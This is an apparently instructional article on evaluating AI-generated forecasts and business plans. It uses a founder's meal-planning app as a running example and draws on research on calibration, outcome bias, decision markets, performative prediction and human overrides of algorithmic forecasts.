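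| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

They put the overall pace at roughly 65%, but this figure depends on how they combined the 15 predictions. Because seven concerned computing power, they averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their choice was reasonable, since computing power is a weaker measure of progress than what AI systems can do. But a reader can't rule out that the result influenced the choice. Writing down the rule in April 2025 would have removed that doubt.

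Some of the scenario's predictions were also unclear. The length of programming task that AI systems could complete with 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the authors' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error. A log entry with the exact prediction would have shown which figure to use for scoring.

Another prediction got a poor grade largely because its starting estimate was later revised down, as AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader. In early 2025, before a study by the research organisation METR suggested a smaller effect, the authors had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. By late 2025, their estimate had reached about the level at which the scenario had started. The grade is a fair test of the published figures, but it is little guide to how fast the effect was growing.

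Averages also confused readers. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, someone cited 80% as the grade for AI companies' revenue, but that figure combined revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuation, which was behind.

The authors judged most predictions without numbers to be on pace. Some were easy, and the authors note that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it. Other predictions were too vague to settle. For example, the scenario says developers update their models "frequently", and one reader who had expected daily or weekly updates gave that prediction a B or B-minus.

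In August 2026, AI Futures Project published a new estimate of 70% to 90%. The authors had also dropped older predictions about test scores and computing power, left out one about Chinese computing power for lack of data, and changed how they graded the effect on research, so the new estimate doesn't mean that progress had caught up. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public mind, as measured by a survey. They now wonder whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but almost any failed forecast could be excused by questioning the measure afterwards.

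The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which didn't happen. A pace of 75% means that events are following the scenario more slowly than written, so it can't describe an error like that. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, acknowledged on the podcast AXRP's *50* (2026) that they had accepted a less likely scenario in order to give more detail.

The founder could grade his plan in the same way. It assumed subscribers would grow evenly to 2,000 in month 12, which means 1,000 in month 6. The app had 620 in month 6, or 62% of that target, and at the same pace it would reach 2,000 in about month 19. If sign-ups have stalled since month 4, it may never reach 2,000.

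## What an outcome can and cannot show about a plan

The meal-planning app missed its month 6 target, with 620 subscribers, but a plan's quality doesn't fully determine whether it succeeds. How much the founder can learn from that result depends on how often good and poor plans produce one like it, and on what he wrote down along the way.

### How far one result should move a belief

Suppose good plans for new apps succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 30%, and a founder thinks before the launch that his plan is as likely to be good as poor. If it succeeds, the chance that it was a good plan is

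$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.67.$$

If it fails, the same calculation gives 36%. Either way, he is still far from certain.

A success is twice as common among good plans as among poor ones, so each success doubles the odds that the plan is good. If a founder starts at even odds and uses the same plan in four cities, four independent successes raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. With three successes and one failure, the probability is 82%. But a good plan succeeds four times in a row only 13% of the time, so a founder who insists on a perfect record will reject most good plans.

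The launches also have to be independent. If a television cook praised the app nationally that month, the four successes together are little better evidence than one. The success rates of good and poor plans matter too. If good plans succeeded 90% of the time and poor ones 10%, one success would be enough to raise the probability that a plan is good from 50% to 90%.

### Outcome bias

People often let an outcome change their opinion of a decision even when it gives them no new information about whether the decision was sound. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, showed this in five experiments with students. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students gave his decision an average of 0.85 when the patient recovered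 and −0.05 when the patient died, although the risk was the same in both versions. Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said the outcome should not count, but their ratings still showed the bias.

In another experiment, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated the choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

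The last experiment shows how the bias can lead people to trust the wrong adviser. Students read about a classmate who drew cards for both of them, and each red card won them $20 each. The classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card, but a red card was a reason to stay with the unknown deck. Of the 29 students who read that the classmate had won both draws, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again. Only 3 of the 29 who read that the classmate had lost both draws became more willing, although that classmate had made the better decision.

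The first experiment had only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

One objection is that the participants may have thought the doctor knew more than they did. Baron and Hershey accept this possibility, but reply that the participants had no good reason to think so. They also agree that outcomes are often legitimate evidence. A bad result may suggest that the decision maker ignored a warning that nobody else saw. It can also improve estimates for similar decisions later if the odds are uncertain, just as drawing a card helps to estimate the share of red cards in a deck only if that share is unknown.

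The app's launch was much more like the unknown deck. Nobody knew the true chance of reaching 1,000 subscribers, and the founder couldn't see what the AI system's 80% was based on, so he should let the result lower his opinion of that forecast. The result is less relevant to whether he was right to launch. According to his own log, the target had a 40% chance of being met, and if the launch was worth its cost at those odds, it was a sensible decision even though the app fell short.

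### Four explanations for a failed plan

A plan can fail because its forecasts were wrong, because the firm carried it out badly, because circumstances changed, or because of bad luck. Each explanation calls for a different record:

| Explanation | What might have happened to the app | Record that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast | New subscribers cost $50 each from the first month, when the plan said $40 | The plan's assumptions beside each month's figures |
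| Faulty execution | The firm spent $36,000 on advertising by month 6 instead of $45,000 | A dated list of what the firm did and spent |
| Changed circumstances | A rival made its app free in month 4 | The conditions the plan assumed, with dated notes of any changes |
| Bad luck | A popular food writer agreed to review the app, then fell ill | The results of many similar forecasts |

With these records, the founder can estimate how much the first two contributed. To have 1,000 subscribers in month 6 with 5% cancelling each month, the firm needed about 1,125 sign-ups, which would have cost $45,000 at $40 each. Suppose it spent $36,000 and each sign-up cost $50. It got 720 sign-ups, and 100 of them cancelled, leaving the 620 subscribers.

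At the planned price, $36,000 would have bought 900 sign-ups, so underspending explains 225 of the 405 missing sign-ups and the higher price explains the other 180. This split is only approximate, because the two numbers swap if he allows for the price first. Either way, he can't blame the AI system for the whole shortfall.

The monthly figures may also help to explain the higher cost. If subscribers cost $50 each from the start, the forecast was probably wrong. If the cost jumped when the rival's app became free, circumstances had changed. Even then, the forecast may also have been too confident, because an 80% chance should already allow for new competition. If several plans fail because of "unexpected" rivals, the forecasts were too confident.

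The record of a single launch cannot prove that a plan failed because of bad luck. The founder can suspect bad luck once he has ruled out the other explanations, but anyone can use the same claim to excuse a poor forecast. It is believable only if the forecast log supports it over many plans. Successful plans need the same examination, because a rave review might have brought in 1,000 subscribers even though the advertising budget was badly wrong.

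### Plans that nobody tried

Even complete records cover only the plan that the founder adopted. Perhaps the AI system also drafted a plan to sell the app through supermarkets and gave it a 30% chance of reaching 1,000 subscribers, and he rejected it. He will never know whether 30% was right. If the system regularly underrates such plans, he will keep rejecting them, and his forecast log will never show the mistake.

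This gap can also reward dishonest forecasts. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) studies a proposal by Robin Hanson in which experts forecast the result of every available action. The decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast and pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. Forecasts for the other actions earn nothing, because nobody can score them.

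In one example, a manager must hire one of two developers. The current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the true chances are 70% and 80%. If she says so, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved B's forecast. If she pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and pays her for correcting A's forecast. Nobody will discover that she lied about B, because B never does the work.

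Chen and colleagues show that the manager can remove this incentive by sometimes choosing at random. Every action must have some chance of selection, and the manager divides the expert's score by that chance. If $d_a$ is the chance of choosing action $a$ and $s_a$ is the expected score of the forecast for it, the expert can expect

$$\sum_a d_a \times \frac{s_a}{d_a} = \sum_a s_a.$$

Each score is divided by the chance that the manager hires that developer, so the chances cancel out in the forecaster's expected score. She can't gain by influencing the choice, and she does best by stating what she believes about both developers. If the manager hires the favourite 95% of the time, a score for the other developer is multiplied by 20.

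They also prove that every action must have some chance of selection. If an action has none, two experts who disagree only about that action will expect the same payment, so the payment can't reward the one who tells the truth about it.

In the example, random choice lowers the chance of finishing on time only slightly, from 80% to 79.5% on average, but one time in twenty the manager has to hire the developer she considers worse. Chen and colleagues doubt that managers would do this. Making the random choice rarer doesn't solve the problem, because the largest possible payment grows as the chance shrinks. When the chance is 1%, scores are multiplied by 100. The proof also depends on experts caring only about their average payment and not misleading one another to profit from later rounds.

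In a later article, Chen and colleagues describe an alternative in which the decision-maker asks a single expert to recommend an action and rewards the expert in a way that matches the decision-maker's interests. This may be enough for someone who only needs to choose an action, but it doesn't provide a tested probability for each option.

*Replication Markets* (2020) applies the random method to bets on whether scientific findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Repeating every study would cost too much, so a simple version gives each study a 5% chance of being repeated and multiplies the payments on the selected studies by 20.

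The founder's chatbot earns no money from its forecasts, so he has less reason to fear this kind of lie. He still has the problem of untested options, but he can reduce it for small decisions. For example, he could ask the AI system to forecast the results of 50 small advertisements, then run the ten it favours and four of the other 40, chosen by lottery. When he scores the system, each of those four should count ten times, because it represents ten advertisements that the system rejected. Four results are too few for a reliable score, but he can repeat the lottery each month, which he can't do with the choice of what business to start.

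### Forecasts that change the outcome

Anyone judging a forecast by its outcome also has to consider what people did because of the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

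A sales projection can work in the same way when it sets the marketing budget. Suppose the app would gain 200 subscribers without advertising, and the founder sets his budget in proportion to the forecast, so that each forecast subscriber leads to 0.6 actual ones. If the forecast is $f$, the result is

$$y = 200 + 0.6f.$$

A forecast of 1,000 produces 800 subscribers. If the founder uses 800 as the next forecast, he cuts the budget and gets 680. If he keeps doing this, the forecasts and results both fall towards 500, where they match. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. They prove that repeated updating leads to a stable point when the forecast's influence is weak enough and the measure of error meets certain conditions.

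The forecast of 500 would get a perfect score, but the inaccurate forecast of 1,000 led to 300 more subscribers. Neither score shows whether those subscribers were worth the extra advertising.

Acting on a forecast can also prevent the predicted outcome. If the AI system predicts that 8% of subscribers will cancel next month, the founder may fix the fault that annoys them, and only 4% may leave. The forecast would then be wrong, but it may have been the most useful one in the plan because it prompted the fix.

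Good calibration doesn't rule out these problems. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can be calibrated on outcomes that its forecasts influence, even within detailed subgroups, and still have the largest possible average error. Suppose investors give a set of ventures just enough money for each forecast to come true. If the forecaster gives every venture a 50% chance of success, half succeed, and if it gives every venture a 100% chance, they all do. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has 0.

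The founder can avoid much of the confusion by asking for a forecast that assumes a fixed budget, such as the number of subscribers in month 6 if the firm spends $45,000 on advertising. He should then score the forecast only if the firm spends about that much.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast, such as one that assumes a fixed budget, predicts what will happen if a given condition holds. A causal forecast predicts what difference an action would make. People easily confuse the two, because a question like "What are our chances if we hire a marketer?" could be a request for either.

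Consider 100 invented apps, 40 of which hired a marketer in month 3. The table shows how many reached 1,000 subscribers:

| Early sales | Hired a marketer | Did not hire one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 21 of 28 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Weak | 3 of 12 (25%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| All apps | 24 of 40 (60%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |

An AI system that gives an app a 60% chance of doing well if it hires a marketer and 35% if it doesn't will be perfectly calibrated on these apps. But among apps with similar early sales, those that hired a marketer did no better than the rest. Firms with strong early sales could afford to hire, and they would probably have done well anyway. A founder who hired a marketer to gain the extra 25 percentage points would be disappointed.

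Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of an economy that may be more likely to do badly in the year after the Democrats win an election, simply because a weak economy helped them win. Someone who read this conditional forecast as causal would wrongly blame the voters' choice for the bad year.

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also describes conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. About a year earlier, the Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The staff thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters on these questions and would improve gradually, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person. The Institute was preparing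 a test that should give a better measure within a few months. Alexander gives no scores, and the systems tested earlier are now old, so his account is a reason to be cautious about conditional forecasts but not an estimate of their accuracy.

Combining many conditional forecasts is one way to get closer to a causal one. The founder could ask for the chance of success with and without a marketer for each combination of early sales, price and competition, as the table does for early sales alone. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI system. According to Alexander, at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also fails if it leaves out a factor that matters, such as the founder's skill.

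Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody can rerun the same year with a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay from that point as often as they like. If a player wins 30 of 50 replays after building a port and 20 of 50 without it, the port raised the chance of winning by about 20 percentage points. The researchers can then compare that figure with an AI system's causal forecast.

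The game provides the comparison that business decisions lack, but its rules are much simpler than a market's, so a good score wouldn't show that an AI system can predict the effect of hiring a marketer. Alexander hopes only that the difference in accuracy between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts will be similar in the game and in the real world. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

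### A randomised trial of AI business advice

Researchers can't replay a real business, so the strongest way to judge advice by its results is to give it to some firms, chosen by lottery, and not to others. Luck and changes in the market should affect both groups about equally. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance is then probably an effect of the advice.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran such a trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. About half could ask questions of a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp, which usually replied with three to five practical suggestions. The others received a business training guide, so that the trial could separate the effect of the AI adviser from the effect of getting any help at all. The researchers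 surveyed everyone's revenue and profit three times beforehand and four times in the two months afterwards, and 97% completed all four later surveys.

On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The largest estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). But the researchers had also planned to compare owners whose businesses had been performing above the median with those below it. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser lowered the weaker performers' results by nearly 10% and may have raised the stronger performers' results by over 15%.

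The evidence of harm is firmer than the evidence of benefit. In the 2024 version, the interval for the weaker group lay entirely below zero (−0.15 to −0.03), while the interval for the stronger group included zero (−0.02 to 0.38). The researchers had also planned to split the owners by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, and found no difference in either split. That is a reason for a little caution about the one split that did show a difference, although the result held up in most of their further checks.

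The weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions and got similar suggestions, but they acted on different ones. Among the weaker performers, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Lower prices and more advertising reduce profit if they don't bring in enough customers. The stronger performers were more likely to describe changes that suited their business. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* mentions a cybercafe that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

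Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger performers were better at choosing among the suggestions. This part of the study was exploratory, and there are other possible explanations, such as that the weaker performers lacked the money for anything more ambitious than a discount.

The trial measured the effect of having access to the adviser, so it doesn't show whether any particular suggestion was good. An owner whose profit rose by 15% still can't know what she would have earned without the adviser. Two months is also too short for some changes to raise profit. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might give better advice, but an owner would still have to decide which suggestions to follow.

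A trial in Uganda may provide newer evidence. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) is a registered trial of 332 small-business owners in and around Kampala. Half of them have access for a year, until 15 November 2026, to a language model customised to help them understand their market and attract customers. The researchers will measure sales, profits and business practices, but the registration contains no results yet. According to the registration, the trial doesn't build on any earlier one, so it isn't a direct repeat of the Kenyan study. It also has about half as many owners, so it could easily miss an effect of the size found in Kenya.

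## Changing how much to rely on the next plan

A trial with hundreds of firms can measure the average effect of AI advice, but a founder has to judge his next plan largely from his own log. Suppose the same AI system drafts a plan for his second app, which is for school lunches. The plan has the same price, milestones and probabilities as the first one, and the same first-year revenue of $216,000 after he corrects the arithmetic. His log now contains 20 claims that the system rated 80% likely, and 13 came true.

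### Updating a probability

Taken alone, the log suggests that the system's 80% means 65%. But 20 claims are few, and the founder had some reason to expect 80% before he saw any results. Bayesian updating combines the two. He writes his starting belief, known as the prior, as if it were a set of earlier outcomes, and then adds the real ones. If he gives the stated 80% the weight of ten outcomes, he starts with eight successes and two failures:

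$$\frac{8 + 13}{(8 + 2) + (13 + 7)} = \frac{21}{30} = 0.70$$

Statisticians write the prior as Beta(8, 2) and the updated belief as Beta(21, 9). Each is a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is, and its average is the first number divided by the sum of both. About 95% of the updated curve's weight lies between 53% and 85%, so 70% is still a rough estimate.

The result also depends on the prior:

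| Prior | Updated probability |
|---|---|
| 80%, worth 2 outcomes | 66% |
| 80%, worth 10 outcomes | 70% |
| 80%, worth 50 outcomes | 76% |
| 60%, worth 10 outcomes | 63% |

A prior worth 50 outcomes would need good evidence, such as a live test of the same system on similar questions. The last row might suit someone who thinks plans for small firms are usually too optimistic. The founder should choose a prior before he looks at the results, because otherwise he could pick whichever one gives the answer he wants. The choice matters less as the log grows. With 130 successes in 200 claims, the first three priors would all give between 65% and 68%.

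The calculation also treats the 20 claims as independent. If they come from four plans and carry only as much information as 6.7 independent claims, he should add only a third of each count (4.3 successes and 2.3 failures), which gives 74%. Adding the full counts would count the same evidence several times.

Agreement between AI systems needs a similar discount. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 Metaculus questions that had already been settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three leaned towards predicting that events would happen. With that correlation, three forecasts are worth about

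$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.77} \approx 1.2$$

independent ones. Any group of good forecasters would show some correlation, because an event that nobody could foresee surprises them all, and these models are now old. Even so, a founder who hears 80% from three systems has much less than three confirmations.

If he takes each milestone in the new plan to have a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of reaching all four is $0.70^4$, or 24%, about half the plan's 49%. Allowing for his uncertainty about the 70% raises the chance to 26%, because the same unknown rate applies to all four milestones.

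However, the plan put two of the milestones at 90% and 85%, and his log covers only claims at 80%. Lowering 80% to 70% cuts the odds from 4 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. Cutting the other odds by the same proportion turns 90% into 84% and 85% into 77%, and the chance of meeting all four milestones is then 32%. He can't tell which figure is closer to the truth until he has a record for the higher probabilities. Some forecasting systems build in a correction of this kind; *AIA Forecaster* applies a statistical calibration step to counter its models' biases.

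### Correcting a quantity

For projections, the founder can use the ratios of past results to projected values. Suppose he has five: 0.62, 0.80, 0.70, 1.05 and 0.55. Their geometric mean is

$$(0.62 \times 0.80 \times 0.70 \times 1.05 \times 0.55)^{1/5} \approx 0.73,$$

which turns the projected $216,000 into about $157,000.

Five cases justify only part of that correction. The 95% interval for the typical ratio runs from about 0.53 to 0.99, so the system's true bias might be severe or almost zero. As a simple compromise, he can give "no bias" the same weight as the five results by taking the square root of the factor. This gives 0.85 and a budget of about $184,000. After 20 results, he could give the results four times as much weight as "no bias".

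The ratios also vary widely, and a single correction factor can't account for that. If the next ratio comes from the same distribution as these five, an 80% range for first-year revenue runs from about $103,000 to $238,000. Before he signs a lease, he should check that the firm could survive on the lower figure.

With a longer record, he can look for errors that differ between large and small projections. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fitted a straight line to past forecasts $P$ and outcomes $A$:

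$$A = \alpha + \beta P + v$$

Here $v$ is the part of the outcome that the line doesn't explain. If a forecaster makes no systematic errors, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1. To correct a new forecast, the user replaces $P$ with $\alpha + \beta P$.

One of their examples was a set of ten yearly forecasts of business spending on plant and equipment. The average forecast was $32.0 billion and the average outcome was $32.6 billion, so a single correction factor would have changed almost nothing. But the slope of the fitted line was only 0.605, because the forecasts swung too far in both directions. The line lowers a forecast of $40 billion to about $37.5 billion and raises one of $25 billion to about $28.4 billion.

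Mincer and Zarnowitz also split the average squared error into three parts:

$$E(A-P)^2 = \bigl[E(A)-E(P)\bigr]^2 + (1-\beta)^2\sigma_P^2 + (1-r^2)\sigma_A^2$$

The three parts of the error come from a wrong average, a wrong slope and whatever remains after correcting both. Here $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_A^2$ are the variances of forecasts and outcomes, and $r$ is their correlation. For plant and equipment, the three parts made up 4%, 44% and 52% of the error. In a set of consumer-spending forecasts, the wrong average accounted for 76%, so adding the same constant to each forecast would have removed most of the error.

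Even an unbiased forecaster will look somewhat biased in a small sample, so Mincer and Zarnowitz test whether the intercept's departure from 0 and the slope's departure from 1 could be due to chance. Their correction assumes that the forecasting method and the process behind the outcomes stay basically the same. A founder whose vendor replaces the model every few months can't rely on that assumption.

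### Separate records for different claims

A system may forecast launch dates well and customer numbers badly, so the founder should record the kind of claim and how far ahead it applies. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) runs the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression separately for each horizon and finds that the fitted line departs from the line for perfect forecasts at longer horizons. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), smaller language models overestimated how long movements in a simulated series would last, as people had in an earlier experiment, where people's errors were worse for longer-term forecasts. A good record of forecasting sign-ups one month ahead therefore gives only limited support to a forecast for month 12.

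Splitting a short log leaves very few cases in each group. Suppose ten of the 20 claims concerned dates, of which eight came true, and ten concerned customers, of which five did. The founder can start both groups from his overall 70%, again worth ten outcomes:

| Kind of claim | Own record | Combined with the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 8 of 10 (80%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Customers | 5 of 10 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

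This is called partial pooling. This version is rough because each outcome also helped set the overall rate, but it keeps him from reading too much into a difference of three claims. As each group grows, its estimate depends more on its own record and less on the overall rate.

### When the vendor replaces the model

A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming questions. Average accuracy rose with every update, but on one programming test of 500 problems, each new version failed between 17 and 40 that its predecessor had solved. None of the warning signs that Sheng and Lu tried predicted these failures reliably across all tasks and updates.

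Average scores can fall too. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three generations each of four model families for truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by eight percentage points on average between neighbouring generations, compared with the two or so they would expect from chance, and 19 of the 40 changes were for the worse. They conclude that a score applies only to the version tested. They used small models and mostly unofficial versions of the tests, and neither study covered forecasting, where leading models have usually improved. Their results are a good reason to retest a new model, though they give little reason to assume that it forecasts worse.

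The founder can keep part of the old record by counting each old outcome as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the new version gets nine of its first ten 80% claims right. He starts again from eight successes and two failures and adds both records:

| Weight of the 20 old outcomes | Updated probability |
|---|---|
| Full | 75% |
| One quarter | 81% |
| None | 85% |

No experiment has established how much weight old outcomes should keep after a model update in business forecasting. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models as judges of search results, found that performance could be steadier after minor updates, while major overhauls could disrupt it severely. A sensible habit is to count old outcomes at half weight after a minor update and at a quarter or less after a new model generation. If both versions give nearly the same probabilities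 on the same open questions, the old outcomes can keep more weight.

### When a check is worth its price

A track record also helps the founder decide what to check. Suppose a cost estimate in the new plan has a 30% chance of being wrong, an error would cost $10,000, and an accountant charges $500 for a check that catches 80% of such errors. The expected saving is

$$0.30 \times 0.80 \times \$10{,}000 = \$2{,}400,$$

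or $1,900 after the fee. If the record improves until the chance of an error is below 6.25%, the check costs more than it saves. Someone who still pays for it is relying too little on the AI system.

The $2,400 is correct only if the founder can fix any error he finds at no cost. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who has to redo the task after detecting an error and may fail again. If the founder's repairs cost $600 each and succeed 75% of the time, the net gain falls from $1,900 to about $1,160.

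The added value of a more thorough check comes only from the additional errors it catches. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this rule for chains of AI agents. If a second accountant charges $1,200 instead of $500 and catches 95% of errors instead of 80%, the founder would pay $700 more to save $450, so the founder should hire the cheaper one.

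A check by another AI system may cost almost nothing, but the second system may share the first one's mistakes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a checker that errs in 2% of ordinary cases but in up to 100% of cases where a shared failure occurs. If a quarter of the errors that the check would normally catch come from an assumption both systems share, its catch rate falls from 80% to 60% and the saving falls to $1,800. When the budget is limited and all checks cost the same, the paper's rule is to start where a check removes the most expected error.

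A cheap check can also show when to pay for a better one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that, if the cheap check's score is a reliable probability that an answer is right, the best policy is to accept high scores, reject low ones and pay for the expensive check in between. Suppose the expensive check is reliable and costs $500, accepting a wrong claim costs $10,000 and rejecting a right one costs $2,000. The founder should accept a claim that is more than 95% likely to be right, reject one that is less than 25% likely, and otherwise pay for the check. If rejecting a right claim cost him more, the lower limit would fall and more claims would be worth checking.

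### Steps that can and cannot be undone

Sometimes the founder can also decline to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works out when an AI agent should act on stored information, verify it first or hold back, and the same reasoning applies to a business step that depends on a forecast. Suppose the forecast has a 30% chance of being wrong, holding back costs $2,000 in lost profit, and a $500 check gives the right verdict 80% of the time. If the founder goes ahead only when the check is favourable, his expected costs are:

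| Loss if the forecast is wrong | Go ahead | Check first | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | **$900** | $1,440 | $2,000 |
| $8,000 | $2,400 | **$1,740** | $2,000 |
| $30,000 | $9,000 | $3,060 | **$2,000** |

With these figures, he should act without checking if the possible loss is below $5,250, and hold back if it is above about $12,300.

If he can reverse a step, he risks only the money spent before he notices the problem and the cost of reversing it, so he can try a new price for a week on modest evidence. He can't reverse a three-year lease, so he should count the whole commitment as the possible loss. An unfavourable record should make him much more careful about the lease than about the price.

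Staged commitment splits a large step into smaller ones and sets a test before each payment. Suppose the school-lunch app costs $60,000 to launch and earns $100,000 if it succeeds, which has a 50% chance. Launching it all at once loses $10,000 on average. Now suppose the first $10,000 of that budget pays for a trial in one town, and the trial gives the right verdict 80% of the time:

$$0.40 \times \$40{,}000 - 0.10 \times \$60{,}000 - 0.50 \times \$10{,}000 = \$5{,}000$$

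In 40% of cases, a good app passes the trial and earns $40,000 after costs. In 10%, a bad app passes and loses everything. In the remaining 50%, the founder stops after the trial. Because he can stop, he now gains $5,000 on average, even though the forecast hasn't improved.

He has to write down the passing mark before the trial, for example 200 subscribers at no more than $50 each, or he will be tempted to lower it afterwards. Launching in stages also gives a rival time to launch first, and a small trial can look better than the full launch will be because the most eager families sign up early.

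### When a person's correction makes things worse

Overruling the AI system's forecast because the founder prefers his own judgement can be a form of underreliance. Companies have long records of such overrides, because managers routinely adjust sales forecasts made by software. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), by Fildes and Goodwin, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies, one of them a retailer. At the other three, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points. Large adjustments tended to help, apparently because people made them only when they had good information, while small ones made little difference or made the forecasts worse.

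Downward adjustments helped far more than upward ones. At the same three companies, more than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, as when software predicts sales of 600, a manager raises this to 650 and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that a ban on upward adjustments would have improved accuracy by over 20 points. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, a later analysis of about 147,000 forecasts, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. They saw little evidence that people made good use of information the software lacked.

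These studies concern conventional statistical software, which has no built-in tendency towards optimism. An AI-written growth plan may be too optimistic, so downward corrections could help even more. But if the founder has already applied a correction factor, he shouldn't cut the projection again just because AI plans are usually too optimistic.

Overrides can also reduce profit, as Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found in two field experiments at the online retailer Zalando, where managers could overrule a pricing algorithm. This was especially true of interventions that the researchers had predicted to be unpromising. In an experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021)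 suggests that merchants choose which products to stock and the algorithm uses those choices to allocate the stock.

The founder can do much the same with a chatbot. If he knows that two schools have promised to recommend the app, he should add this to the prompt and ask for a new forecast before changing the number himself. He also shouldn't average his view with the AI's by default, because in the Kickstarter test, combining a person's ranking with the best model's was less accurate than using the model's ranking alone.

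He should log every override with the AI system's original forecast, his own figure and the reason, all before the outcome. The value of an override is the AI's error minus his:

| Reason for the override | AI's forecast of sign-ups | Founder's forecast | Actual | Value of the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It feels too low" | 120 | 150 | 110 | −30 |
| Payments will be down for a week | 200 | 140 | 150 | +40 |
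| "Slightly cautious" | 90 | 95 | 100 | +5 |

He can subtract Brier scores for probabilities in the same way. His 40% for the first app's subscriber target scored 0.16 and the AI system's 80% scored 0.64, so his judgement improved the score on that claim by 0.48. If he holds back from a step that the system recommended, he should log that decision too and record what he expected the step to earn, although he may never learn what it would have earned.

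Writing down reasons may itself prevent some bad overrides. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports that people make fewer needless adjustments when they have to document why. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. *Forecasting* also notes that a rare large error can destroy trust in a forecasting program that is accurate overall.

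Each number in the log also needs a label for what it means, such as "forecast" or "staffing target". At the retailer, upward adjustments appeared to raise the average error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that its forecasters were often estimating the stock needed to prevent a shortage, which exceeds expected sales. If the founder raises a forecast of 500 sign-ups to 550 so that the support team can cope with a busy month, he should enter 550 as a staffing target and leave the forecast at 500.

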